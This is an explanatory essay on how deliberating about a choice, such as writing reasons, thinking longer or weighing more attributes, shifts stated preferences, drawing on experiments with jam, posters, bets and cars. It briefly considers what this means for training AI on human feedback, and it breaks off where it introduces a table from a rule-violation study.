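# How Deliberating About Choices Changes Stated Preferences, and What This Means for Training AI on Human Preferences

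## What a stated preference is and what it means for one to change

A stated preference is what a person says, rates or ranks as better when asked. Pollsters, market researchers and psychologists collect stated preferences, and much of their work assumes that people already had these preferences in mind before being asked. Experiments since the 1950s have cast doubt on this as a general assumption, because people who have just made, explained or defended a choice sometimes change an answer they gave a few minutes earlier. Researchers agree much less on what these changes mean than on whether they happen.

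Psychologists have run experiments similar to this hypothetical one. A student rates two posters from 1 to 9. She gives a print of Monet's water lilies a 7 and a photograph of a cat with a funny caption a 5. The experimenter then asks her to write down why she likes or dislikes each. She finds plenty to write about the cat but little about the Monet, except that it is pretty. When she rates the posters again, she gives the Monet a 6 and the cat a 7. The experimenter offers her one to keep, and she takes the cat.

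### Four senses of "preference"

Both pairs of ratings are stated preferences. The poster she carries home indicates a revealed preference for the cat, meaning a preference inferred from what a person chooses.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations are salient, instead of recalling it. If the student had never thought about either poster before, her second ratings probably relied on the reasons she had just written. Her first ratings may also have been constructed, but from other considerations, such as the immediate look of the pictures. A reflective preference is what she would prefer after adequate information and thought, though philosophers disagree about what counts as adequate. Five minutes of writing involves some thought, but we can't tell from the ratings whether it brought her closer to her reflective preference or further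 from it.

The four terms describe different things, so more than one can apply to the same preference. "Stated" and "revealed" describe how an observer learns of a preference, "constructed" describes how it came about, and "reflective" names a standard that an answer may or may not meet. The same rating can be stated, constructed and possibly reflective. Choices can be constructed too, so what people do may not always show their preferences better than what they say. Research on attitudes to risk provides some evidence for this. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. It found that people's descriptions of themselves were more stable over time than their behaviour in risk tasks, and that the measures agreed poorly with one another.

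### Why psychologists doubt that preferences are read off from memory

Standard theories of rational choice assume that a person's ranking of two options does not depend on how the options are described or which of several equivalent questions the person is asked. Someone with a complete ranking stored in memory would meet both conditions. In the 1970s, psychologists published evidence that people often have no such ranking.

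*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in a shop where 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the right-most over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice using a theory of what would plausibly make someone choose that thing, rather than any memory of how they made the choice. Their explanation is right only when the theory happens to fit. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely give reasons that were not the real causes.

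The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It asked about quality, which is not quite the same as liking, and because the pairs did not differ, nobody could have had a prior preference among them to recall. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also admit to picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that the study has been taken to discredit introspection about deciding, when it tests knowledge of what caused the decision. That may well be right about introspection, but it does not affect the narrower result that matters here, which is that a person can give a fluent and honest reason for a choice that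 something else produced.

The other evidence concerned the rankings themselves. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. They asked 173 male students which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone who prefers the safe bet ought to want more money for it, yet 127 of the students (73%) put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite mismatch was rare, and 83% of the students never produced it.

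Could this be carelessness? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the idea with a small model. Suppose that a proportion *p* of the true preferences favour the safe bet, that choosing and pricing both draw on these same preferences, and that people slip at some fixed rate in each task. Write *a* for the share of responses that favour the safe bet in both tasks and *d* for the share that favour the long shot in both. Let *b* be the share that choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and *c* the share with the reverse mismatch. The slip rates then drop out of the algebra, leaving

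*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

The left side is at most 0.25 for any real proportion. The students' answers (*a* = 0.085, *b* = 0.425, *c* = 0.031, *d* = 0.459) put the right side at about 0.29, and two other experiments gave values above 0.25. So no rate of random slips, at least of this simple kind, can produce the pattern.

The result has held up unusually well. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a replication on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the players who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. It also describes how two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the finding with an experiment that addressed thirteen possible objections, but still got the reversals. Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

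The most likely explanation is that people overprice bets with large prizes. When asked to name a price for a bet, they start from the prize amount and adjust downward, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when choosing between bets, so they give more weight to the odds. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash, as one would expect if asking for a sum of money draws attention to the money in the prize.

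Slovic uses results like these to argue for what is now called the constructed-preference view. When options are complex or unfamiliar, people build their preferences on the spot, partly from the question itself, rather than looking them up on a "master list". Popular versions of this view tend to omit its limits. People don't need to construct a preference for something as familiar as their usual breakfast. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, take a middle position in which people assemble an answer from remembered reactions and past choices, so preferences are neither fixed nor built from nothing each time. On their account, being asked can also have a lasting effect. They cite research in which people who answered one question about whether they intended to buy a computer went on to buy about a third more of them over the following months. Kanwal and Tran (2026),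 in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and call every elicitation "an intervention in preference formation". That is probably true as a general statement, but we can't infer from it how large the intervention is for any particular question.

### What a changed answer can mean

The student put the Monet ahead, and then the cat. At least four different things could have happened.

Writing about the cat may have made her like it more. She may have corrected a mistake, perhaps because she hadn't read the caption properly the first time, in which case her taste is the same but she is now applying it to the right object. Her answers may have been noisy both times because she likes the two posters almost equally, so a third rating could go either way. Or she may like the Monet as much as ever but report it differently, because she wrote almost nothing in its favor on the page she just handed in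 and would rather not give a score that clashes with it.

The ratings look the same in all four cases, so researchers need other evidence to separate them.

Noise is the easiest to underestimate. People who face the same choice several times do not always choose the same way. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had 101 people choose repeatedly between bets and various sure sums, and inferred from those choices what each bet was worth to each person. Only 10 of the 101 then showed a strict reversal in either direction. When Loomes and Pogrebna asked people to name prices directly, the familiar one-sided reversals returned strongly. So both noise and construction contribute. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, also needed both imprecise evaluations and the overpricing of long shots to explain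 how long people took to choose. Not all variation is error, however. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, found that people varied their answers to repeated lottery choices in ways that difficulty and mental load could not explain, and that this variation was associated with conflicts between the lotteries' salient features. In the poster example, an experimenter who wants to attribute the change to writing needs a second group of students who rate the posters twice and write nothing.

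Researchers can test whether people regard an earlier answer as a mistake by showing them the conflict and letting them decide. In a 2022 study by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, participants said which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to obey, chose among lotteries, and then saw where their choices had broken the rules they had picked. They could change the choice, give up the rule, do both, or do neither. Many changed the choice. In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the data rule by rule and found that only two of the six rules accounted for the tendency to change choices to fit the rules, measured against deliberately perverse control rules. One was transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). The other was that adding or removing a third option should not alter the preference between two others. A new experiment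 with 451 people confirmed the pattern for this second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues found no good evidence that people saw violations of the other four rules as mistakes. They suspect that some of these rules are too complicated for people to notice the violation, which would leave open what people would do if they did notice.

It is hard to tell a changed liking from a changed report, because either may change without the other. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which volunteers agreed to a second round of electric shocks, some for a good reason and some for a flimsy one. Those with the flimsy reason had weaker physiological reactions to the shocks and learned better while receiving them, as if the shocks now hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. Presumably a report can also change without a change in the underlying response, so it helps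 to have some measure other than a second rating.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds is not very reliable. In a study by Daryl Bem and a colleague, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, students wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions changed noticeably. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students said they had held the same opinions then. Students in the control group recalled their old opinions accurately.

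### Yardsticks for a better preference

Even someone who knew exactly what had happened to the student would still not know whether her second answer was an improvement. Researchers who call one preference better than another rely on one or more of these yardsticks:

- Agreement with experts: do her ratings resemble those of people who know about pictures?
- Later satisfaction: is she glad of the poster some weeks on?
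- Stability over time: would she give the same ratings next month?
- Consistency with her own principles: does the answer fit rules or values that she accepts?
- Prediction of behaviour: do the ratings foretell which poster she hangs up?
- Endorsement on reflection: does she stand by the answer once she sees how she came to it?

Which of them to use depends partly on what the answer is for. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare measuring a constructed preference to architecture rather than archaeology, and call for a "building code" that takes account of whether the measurer wants to predict or to design. A shop ordering posters can rely on ratings that predict sales, however they were produced. The student has more reason to care whether she will like looking at the poster.

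The same answer can also be acceptable by one yardstick and not by another. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had three times chosen a nearly certain win of 400 points over a chance of about one in three of winning 1,600, but had priced the safe bet at 400 and the long shot at 550. When Lichtenstein pointed out the contradiction, he had "no qualms". She then led him through a money pump, a series of trades that he accepted one by one. He bought the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and sold that back for 401. This left him with no bet and 149 points poorer, and he could see that the cycle might go on forever. He granted that his answers were inconsistent and that he might change something, but said that a price below 400 for the long shot would not be right and that he would not be happier playing it. Consistency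 requires changing at least one of his answers, but on reflection he could not find one that he was willing to give up.

He was one of eleven people whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed in this way. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the money pump, and two never did. The interviewer became more and more directive with anyone who held out, so some of the nine who changed an answer may have altered only what they reported rather than corrected a mistake.

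Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on human judgments of its outputs, which assumes that the judges have preferences to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that on contested questions of value, judges often have no preferences, or only constructed ones. When the researchers removed the least consistent judges from a set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

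## How explaining a preference can change it

One way to make people deliberate about a preference is to ask them to explain it. In experiments on reasons analysis, participants write down why they like or dislike something before they rate or choose it, and researchers compare them with participants who wrote about something else. Timothy Wilson, who co-authored the stocking study, and his colleagues at the University of Virginia did most of this work. The stocking study suggested that people often give wrong reasons for a preference, and Wilson went on to test whether giving reasons can also change the preference.

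### Jam and psychology courses

In the best-known experiment, Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among five brands of strawberry jam with the ratings of trained tasters. The brands ranged from the tasters' favourite to one at or near the bottom of their ranking.

According to a teaching video about the experiment by the psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, each student tasted a spoonful of every jam. Half of them then wrote why they liked or disliked each one, supposedly to organise their thoughts, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their college major. The experimenter threw these sheets away. A second experimenter, who did not know which sheet a student had filled in, handed out forms for rating the jams from 1 to 9, and the students dropped the completed forms into a covered box.

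Wilson and Schooler calculated how closely each student's ranking of the jams matched the tasters' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 among students who had given reasons, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an excerpt from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks. The 0.11 average was not reliably different from zero.

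This measure is rough because there were only five jams. A student who swapped the tasters' first and third choices but otherwise agreed with them would score 0.6, and one who swapped their first and fourth would score 0.1. A single student's score therefore means very little, and the finding depends on the difference between the averages of two groups of about 25.

The second experiment was larger and closer to a real decision. Wilson and Schooler gave 243 students detailed information about nine psychology courses. The control group just read it. The reasons group wrote down why they would or would not want to take each course. A third group stopped at every piece of information and rated whether it made them more or less likely to take the course. The "experts" this time were students who had already taken the courses. The researchers checked both how participants rated the courses and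 which ones they later registered for.

Both kinds of introspection led to choices that agreed less with the experts. The students who wrote reasons gave ratings that did not differ significantly from the control group's. They differed only at registration, where they were less likely to sign up for the well-regarded courses. Rating every piece of information had a stronger effect than writing reasons in this experiment, the larger of the paper's two, although people usually cite the paper as evidence against explaining one's preferences.

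### Posters to take home

Comparing people's preferences with experts' has a weakness, because someone who prefers a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake if she enjoys eating it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues acknowledged this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993) and designed an experiment that asked participants some weeks later how satisfied they were with their own choices.

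Forty-three women at the University of Virginia each sat about three metres from five posters. Two were art posters (Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises) that had been popular in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had been much less popular. The reasons group got half a page per poster to describe why they liked or disliked it, while the control group answered questions about their major, choice of university and career plans. As in the jam experiment, the experimenter threw the reasons away before anyone rated the posters.

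After the ratings, the experimenter told each woman that the study was over, offered her a poster as a surprise gift, and left the room. The posters were rolled up in bins with only their blank backs showing, so she could not see which one the woman had taken when she returned. The researchers identified the choice later by counting the remaining posters.

| Poster | Rating, control | Rating, reasons | Took it, control | Took it, reasons |
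|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, irises | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Monet, water lilies | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Cartoon of animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Women who had given reasons rated both art posters lower, and all three humorous ones higher, than the control group did. In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) in the reasons group. Writing reasons therefore seems to have changed the choice of perhaps three women in ten, though the Monet was still the favourite in both groups.

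At the end of the semester, a different experimenter phoned the women, on average 25 days after they had chosen, and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. The reasons group was less satisfied than the control group, averaging −0.26 on a standardised scale compared with 0.26 (*p* = 0.02).

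The samples are small for such a well-known result. The satisfaction gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, but with 40 people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.4. The difference in choices is also fragile. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.02, but if one more woman in the control group had taken a humorous poster, the *p*-value would have been about 0.07.

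In the experiment, two randomly formed groups ended up with different preferences, and the researchers infer that writing reasons caused the difference. Nobody rated the posters before writing, so the experiment does not show that any particular woman changed her mind.

### How reasons could lead to a different choice

Wilson and colleagues think the change begins when people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words. A person may like a Monet without knowing why. When someone asks her to explain her feeling, she mentions whatever comes to mind most easily, such as that the colours are a bit dull or that a haystack is a boring subject.

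The women's lists fit this description. On average, the women gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92). Their reasons for liking and disliking each art poster were closer to even (1.59 against 1.20). Since nearly everyone in the control group took an art poster, these lists probably don't accurately reflect what makes such posters appealing to students.

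People adopt the attitude that their reasons imply. A research assistant scored how much liking each woman's reasons implied, and this score correlated at 0.93 with her later ratings and at 0.58 with which poster she took. In *Self-Knowledge*, a review of this research, Wilson and Dunn (2004) add that people do not realise their reasons are incomplete or inaccurate, so they assume their attitude must be the one their reasons imply.

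The reasons fade over time. A woman who hangs a poster over her bed does not list its merits every time she looks at it. She goes back to judging pictures the way she usually does, and comes to regret a choice she made differently.

A small calculation shows how this could reverse a choice without any change in what someone thinks of the details. Suppose that the student in the earlier poster example judges pictures on two attributes, their look and their subject. She gives the Monet 7.5 for look and 5 for subject, and the cat 4 for look and 9 for subject. Her overall rating is a weighted average,

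rating = *w* × look + (1 − *w*) × subject,

where *w* is the weight she puts on look.

| Weight on look | Monet | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (her usual weighting) | 7 | 5 |
| 0.4 (after writing reasons) | 6 | 7 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 6.25 | 6.5 |

She usually cares mostly about look, so the Monet scores two points higher. But a funny caption is easier to write about than the look of a painting. If writing lowers *w*, her weight on look, from 0.8 to 0.4, the cat scores one point higher. The order reverses once *w* drops below 8/15, or about 0.53. Her individual scores haven't changed, and she still finds the Monet much better to look at. When her usual weighting returns a few weeks later, she gives the cat on her wall a 5 again and would give the Monet a 7.

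The last row of the table illustrates what probably happened to the students who rated every piece of information about the courses. Wilson and Schooler think that this kind of introspection makes judgments more moderate, so that people discriminate less between the alternatives. Someone who has to evaluate every fact, including those she would normally have skipped, is likely to give them more similar weights. In the example, equal weights shrink the gap between the posters from two points to a quarter of a point. With a gap that small, ordinary noise in her answers could put either poster first.

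Analysing reasons did not flatten the poster ratings in this way. Wilson and colleagues subtracted each woman's lowest rating from her highest and found no significant difference between the groups. The women who wrote reasons distinguished between the posters about as sharply as the others did, but they favoured different ones.

### Other explanations

In the MIT Press Reader, Newell and Shanks raise two objections to the jam experiment. Both are reasonable, though Newell and Shanks have a position to defend, since they argue more generally that there is little evidence for unconscious influences on decisions.

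The students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they thought someone would check whether they were consistent. In that case, only their reports changed, not how much they liked the jams. The researchers had tried to prevent this by throwing the reasons away and collecting the ratings anonymously. The poster experiment is stronger evidence against this explanation because the women also took home different posters, which they chose alone in the room with no reason to think anyone was keeping track. Some may still have wanted to seem consistent to themselves, but that is hard to distinguish from adopting the attitude their reasons implied.

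The other objection is that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they had to explain tastes they were already starting to forget or mix up. Five students in an early version of the experiment wrote their reasons straight after each jam, and their rankings agreed better with the experts'. Five students are too few to settle the question, but poor memory could well have contributed to the jam result. It is a much less likely explanation for the poster result, because the posters were in front of the women as they wrote.

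The jam result could arise simply because the reasons group gave noisier answers, since noise alone would pull the correlation with the experts towards zero. But noise would not produce a shift towards all three humorous posters and away from both art posters.

Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, examined the mechanism using a modified version of the course experiment. Students read course descriptions and said which courses they intended to take. Those who reflected on how they were deciding processed the information less thoroughly than the control group, and generally distinguished less between important and unimportant facts. Tordesillas and Chaiken suggest that introspection limited students' ability to work through the material systematically, which would mean they thought too little about the courses rather than too much.

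This explanation differs from Wilson's, in which people can use the information but give too much weight to the wrong parts of it. It also makes the two kinds of introspection harder to distinguish, because failing to separate important facts from unimportant ones is close to what Wilson and Schooler described in students who rated everything. Each explanation may be right for different materials. A course description is a list of facts that takes effort to read and combine, but a person can take in a poster at a glance, so there is less processing for introspection to disrupt.

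Tordesillas and Chaiken also considered whether the students had deliberately changed their approach to suit the situation. They rejected this explanation because the students indicated that they had not weighted the information as they should have. This is odd evidence to rely on in this field, since it assumes that people can tell how they weighted information.

The final step of Wilson's account, in which the old weighting returns, has the least support. If it explains the regret, the women who changed their choice should be unhappy, and those who still took an art poster after writing reasons should not. The six women in the reasons group who took a humorous poster and answered the phone were the least satisfied, at −0.45. But the 14 who took an art poster averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the 19 women in the control group who did so. Some of the 14 may have switched between the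 Monet and the Van Gogh. Just before choosing, they had also rated their poster higher than the control group rated theirs (8.50 against 7.85), so writing about it may have temporarily raised their liking. With groups this small, neither explanation is easy to test. Wilson and colleagues say that the return of the old weighting needs more direct verification.

### Who changes, and about what

People who know a subject well seem to change their attitudes less when they analyse their reasons. Wilson and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which Wilson, Kraft and Dunn tested this with political attitudes. People who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after analysing their reasons, but knowledgeable people did not. This seems to be because people who follow politics tend to have beliefs that all favour the same side, so whichever ones come to mind support the attitude they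 already had. People who don't follow politics are more likely to have mixed beliefs, and the few that come to mind can favour either side.

Wilson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the poster experiment, using the number of art courses a woman had taken as a measure of her knowledge. Among women who had taken few, those who wrote reasons rated the art posters lower on average than the control group did (5.56 against 7.39) and the humorous posters higher (6.08 against 3.63). Among women who had taken more, both groups rated the art posters about the same (6.50 with reasons, 6.25 without), and those who wrote reasons rated the humorous posters only somewhat higher (4.97 against 4.17).

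The group means look impressive, but the statistical evidence that knowledge mattered is weaker. The interaction that would show that writing reasons affected the more and less knowledgeable women differently had a *p*-value of 0.10 for the ratings and 0.14 for later satisfaction, and there was no sign of an interaction for which poster they took. The researchers did find a significant difference in satisfaction when they compared the less knowledgeable women who wrote reasons with everyone else. That test is legitimate because they had predicted the pattern, but it would also be significant if knowledge made only a modest difference. The political study is better evidence for the role of knowledge.

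Whether explaining a preference changes it also depends on what people are judging. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. There are only a few plausible reasons for liking one, and they are probably the real ones, so explaining the preference should do no harm. Even a wrong reason is harmless if it agrees with the feeling. Someone who likes a painting and says it has nice colours will go on liking it, even if the colours weren't the reason.

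Not all introspection has this effect. In other experiments, people who concentrated on how they felt about something, without trying to explain it, did not change their attitudes in the same way. The writing in these studies was brief, and it is less clear whether a longer, more careful analysis would help. When Wilson and a colleague asked people in a study of dating relationships to analyse their reasons on four separate occasions, their attitudes changed about as much as when people did it once.

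No direct replication of the jam experiment seems to have appeared, although a small or unpublished one could easily have gone unnoticed. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's video presents the original findings and reports no new sample. Related experiments have had similar results. Wilson and Dunn list studies in which analysing reasons weakened the link between people's stated feelings and their later behaviour, and made people worse at predicting what they would do. But nearly all of these studies come from Wilson and his collaborators. We can be fairly confident that writing reasons can shift a preference that someone does not hold firmly, but how large or common the shift is remains uncertain.

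### Whether the new preference is worse

The subtitle of *Thinking too much* says that introspection can reduce the "quality" of preferences. For jam, quality meant agreement with trained tasters. This standard is defensible because the untrained students in the control group agreed with the tasters fairly well, so the tasters were presumably responding to something that ordinary people also enjoy. The standard for courses is better, because the experts were fellow students reporting on courses they had taken.

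But agreement with experts can fall for different reasons. One student may talk herself into liking a bad jam because she found something clever to write about its texture. Another may notice, while writing, that she has always liked sour jam and that the experts' favourite is too sweet for her. Both students would lower the average correlation, but only the first has made her preference worse.

The correlation is also weak evidence against analysis in general, because expert tasters analyse jam for a living. Newell and Shanks point out that these tasters have developed a vocabulary for fine distinctions, which most students lack. Analysis may cause problems when people lack the words to describe what they taste.

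Later satisfaction is a better standard for a poster than agreement with experts, because the person judging the poster is the one who has to live with it. The group that gave reasons was less satisfied with their posters, which is evidence against the objection that disagreeing with experts harms nobody. That evidence covers only posters, because nobody has shown that the students who gave reasons in the jam study went on to enjoy their jam less.

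Satisfaction also depends on when researchers measure it. Just before choosing, the women in the reasons group liked the poster they were about to take at least as much as the control group did. They were less happy with it 25 days later. By then, on Wilson's account, they had gone back to their usual weighting. Calling the choice a mistake means siding with the later judgment. That seems right for a poster that will hang on a wall for months, but much less obviously right for a choice whose effects are over in an hour.

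The same difficulty affects the evidence about behaviour. The attitudes people express after analysing their reasons predict their later behaviour poorly, but if the old weighting has returned by then, this would happen whichever weighting was better. When the women chose a poster straight after rating them, their ratings predicted the choice about equally well in both groups. A study of basketball fans, which Wilson and Dunn also mention, avoids the problem because a game has a result. Fans who analysed their reasons predicted the results less accurately. This is good evidence that analysing reasons can make a judgment worse, but a preference, unlike a forecast, can't be checked against a result.

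Wilson and colleagues say their account assumes that people left to themselves often form preferences that suit them. Most changes to a good initial weighting will make it worse, but changing a bad one may well improve it, as Wilson and Schooler also accept. Halberstadt and Wilson later wrote in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection* (2008) that intuitions can absorb irrelevant or invalid information without the person noticing. The poster paper gives fear of public speaking and racial prejudice as examples of feelings that people would do well to examine, even if the effect is only temporary.

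## When more thought makes choices worse, and when it corrects them

The students in the jam and poster studies deliberated by writing down reasons. People often cite these studies as evidence that thinking harder leads to worse choices, but deliberating can also mean spending more time on a choice, weighing more of each option's attributes, or reconsidering a choice that turns out to conflict with a principle one accepts. Someone looking for a flat might think about it for another week, or score every flat for rent, light and noise. She might also realise that she has picked a flat that costs more than another she likes just as much, although she wouldn't knowingly pay extra for nothing. These activities differ enough that we can infer little about one from evidence about another.

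### Thinking for longer

The boldest claim against deliberation is that people choose better among complicated options when they don't consciously think about them. *On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2006) reported four studies in support of this claim. In the first, 80 people read about four fictional cars, each described by either 4 or 12 attributes. The best car had 75% good attributes and the worst had 25%. Half the participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while the others solved anagrams for four minutes, knowing they would have to choose a car afterwards. The people who thought about the cars generally picked the best one when there were 4 attributes but did poorly when there were 12. The distracted people did about equally well in both cases.

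Dijksterhuis and colleagues explain this with unconscious thought theory. In this theory, conscious thought is precise and can apply a strict rule, such as a maximum price, but it can handle only a few things at once. Unconscious thought, meaning thought about a problem while attention is elsewhere, is less precise but can combine a lot of information. They concluded that people should think consciously about simple choices, such as which towels to buy, and leave complex ones, such as which house to buy, to unconscious thought. They saw no reason why this should not also apply to political and managerial decisions.

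This was a lot of advice to draw from so little data. The second study, which also used cars, had only 12 to 14 people in each condition. The other two asked students and shoppers about things they had bought. People who had thought a lot about a complex purchase, such as IKEA furniture, were less satisfied with it than people who had thought little. But the researchers hadn't assigned them to think more or less, and people may well think longest when none of the options is quite right. The researchers also counted anyone who reported little conscious thought as an "unconscious thinker", without any evidence that unconscious thinking had occurred. The main results of all four studies had *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.04.

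Critics soon wrote to *Science* with a more mundane explanation of the car experiment, which Bownds (2006) reprinted in *Complex Choices Better Made Unconsciously?*. They argued that the statements about the cars were easy to confuse, so people who spent four minutes going over them from memory may have mixed them up.

Later experiments gave mixed results, and supporters of the theory argued that the effect appears only under certain conditions, such as when the distracting task is a word search rather than anagrams. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, therefore ran a large replication that met all of these conditions. Each of 399 psychology students chose one of four cars and one of four apartments, making one choice after deliberating and the other after three minutes of word search. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating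 and 61.9% of the time after the word search, which is not a significant difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 points in favour of deliberation to 10 points in favour of distraction. This leaves room for a small benefit of distraction, but not for the 31-point gap in six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory, where the success rates were 31% after deliberation and 62% after distraction.

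Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 comparisons from the published research. Forty-five showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. Distraction had a small average advantage (0.15 standard deviations), but the significant results in its favour came from small studies. After a correction for studies that had probably gone unpublished, the advantage fell to 0.02 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). That correction involves guessing what the missing studies would have found, so the replication is stronger evidence.

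Deliberation may still make a difference. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that most participants made up their minds while reading about the options. About half of the students could stop deliberating whenever they were ready, and they took 23 seconds on average. Those who had to wait the full three minutes said they had needed about 37 seconds. In both groups, deliberation time did not differ significantly between students who chose correctly and those who chose wrongly. If students spent most of the extra time waiting at a screen after they had decided, we can infer little from the experiment about someone who spends a week comparing flats with the listings in front of her.

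The experiments also use an odd standard for a good choice, in which the "best" car is the one with the most good attributes, all counted equally. A participant who cares mainly about safety might prefer a different car, and that choice would be marked wrong. The task measures how well people can keep a tally in their heads, which is only loosely related to whether they know what they like.

### Weighing more attributes

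Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, asked whether people who deliberate give the same ratings twice. In most of their five experiments, they told some participants to think hard about each object and find clear reasons for liking or disliking it, and told others to go by their first impression. After 40 or 50 minutes, the participants rated the same objects again, mixed in with other objects so that they would not remember their first answers.

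In the first experiment, 32 students rated Chinese characters on a 50-point scale. Ratings changed by an average of 7.9 points among those who deliberated and 5.8 among those who did not. Experiments with paintings and jellybeans had similar results. The jellybean experiment also included a group given no instructions about how to judge. Their ratings changed by 3.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the first-impression group and 4.7 for the deliberation group. This suggests that deliberating made people less consistent, rather than that relying on first impressions made them more consistent.

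What students did while deliberating probably matters more than how long they took. The paper's subtitle refers to "thinking too much", but in the first session the students who deliberated spent only 4.6 seconds on each Chinese character, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others. When students rated apartments with only three attributes, deliberation made no difference. With nine attributes, the deliberators' ratings moved by 6.6 points and the others' by 5.2. In the final experiment everyone deliberated, but some judged the characters only on symmetry while others had to consider five attributes. Ratings moved by 5.6 points in the symmetry group and 7.3 in the five-attribute group, although the groups did not differ significantly in how long they took.

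Nordgren and Dijksterhuis think that people who deliberate weight the attributes differently each time. The weighted average from the poster example shows how this would work. If the weight *w* on a poster's look changes by Δ*w* between two occasions, the rating changes by

Δ*w* × (look − subject).

The student gave the cat poster 4 for look and 9 for subject. If her weight on look falls from 0.8 to 0.6, her rating of the cat poster rises from 5 to 6, even though her opinion of its look and subject has not changed. Someone who judges on a single attribute has no weights to vary, so deliberating should not affect the consistency of their ratings in this way.

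This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than five successful experiments would suggest. The *p*-values for the main comparisons were 0.05, 0.05, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.03. Five tests of a real effect would usually produce at least one much smaller value, so luck or selective reporting may have helped. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis also compared only how far the ratings moved. If deliberating led people to use more of the scale, their ratings would move further even if they ranked the objects in the same order both times. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis also cited the 2006 studies on unconscious thought as support, which would be hard to justify today. An earlier experiment by Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone provides better support. In it, people who thought about their reasons before rating faces were less consistent from one face to the next in how they weighted the features.

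Even if the finding is right, a consistent preference is not always a good one. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis point out that someone who judges apartments only by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen will reach the same verdict every time. In their painting experiment, half the pictures came from the Museum of Modern Art and half from the Museum of Bad Art. Students who deliberated judged the paintings less consistently but were not significantly worse at telling which were good.

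### Reconsidering a choice that breaks a rule

People who reconsider a choice may also notice something about it that they had missed. To test this, Nielsen and Rehbeck ran the experiment that Bayle and colleagues reanalysed (*When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022). They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice, using coloured circles to stand for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. On average, about 85% accepted each rule. The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, including many that earlier researchers had found likely to make people break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, about as often as those who had not (24%).

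The table shows what the participants did when they saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. The rows for "opposite" rules describe a control discussed below.

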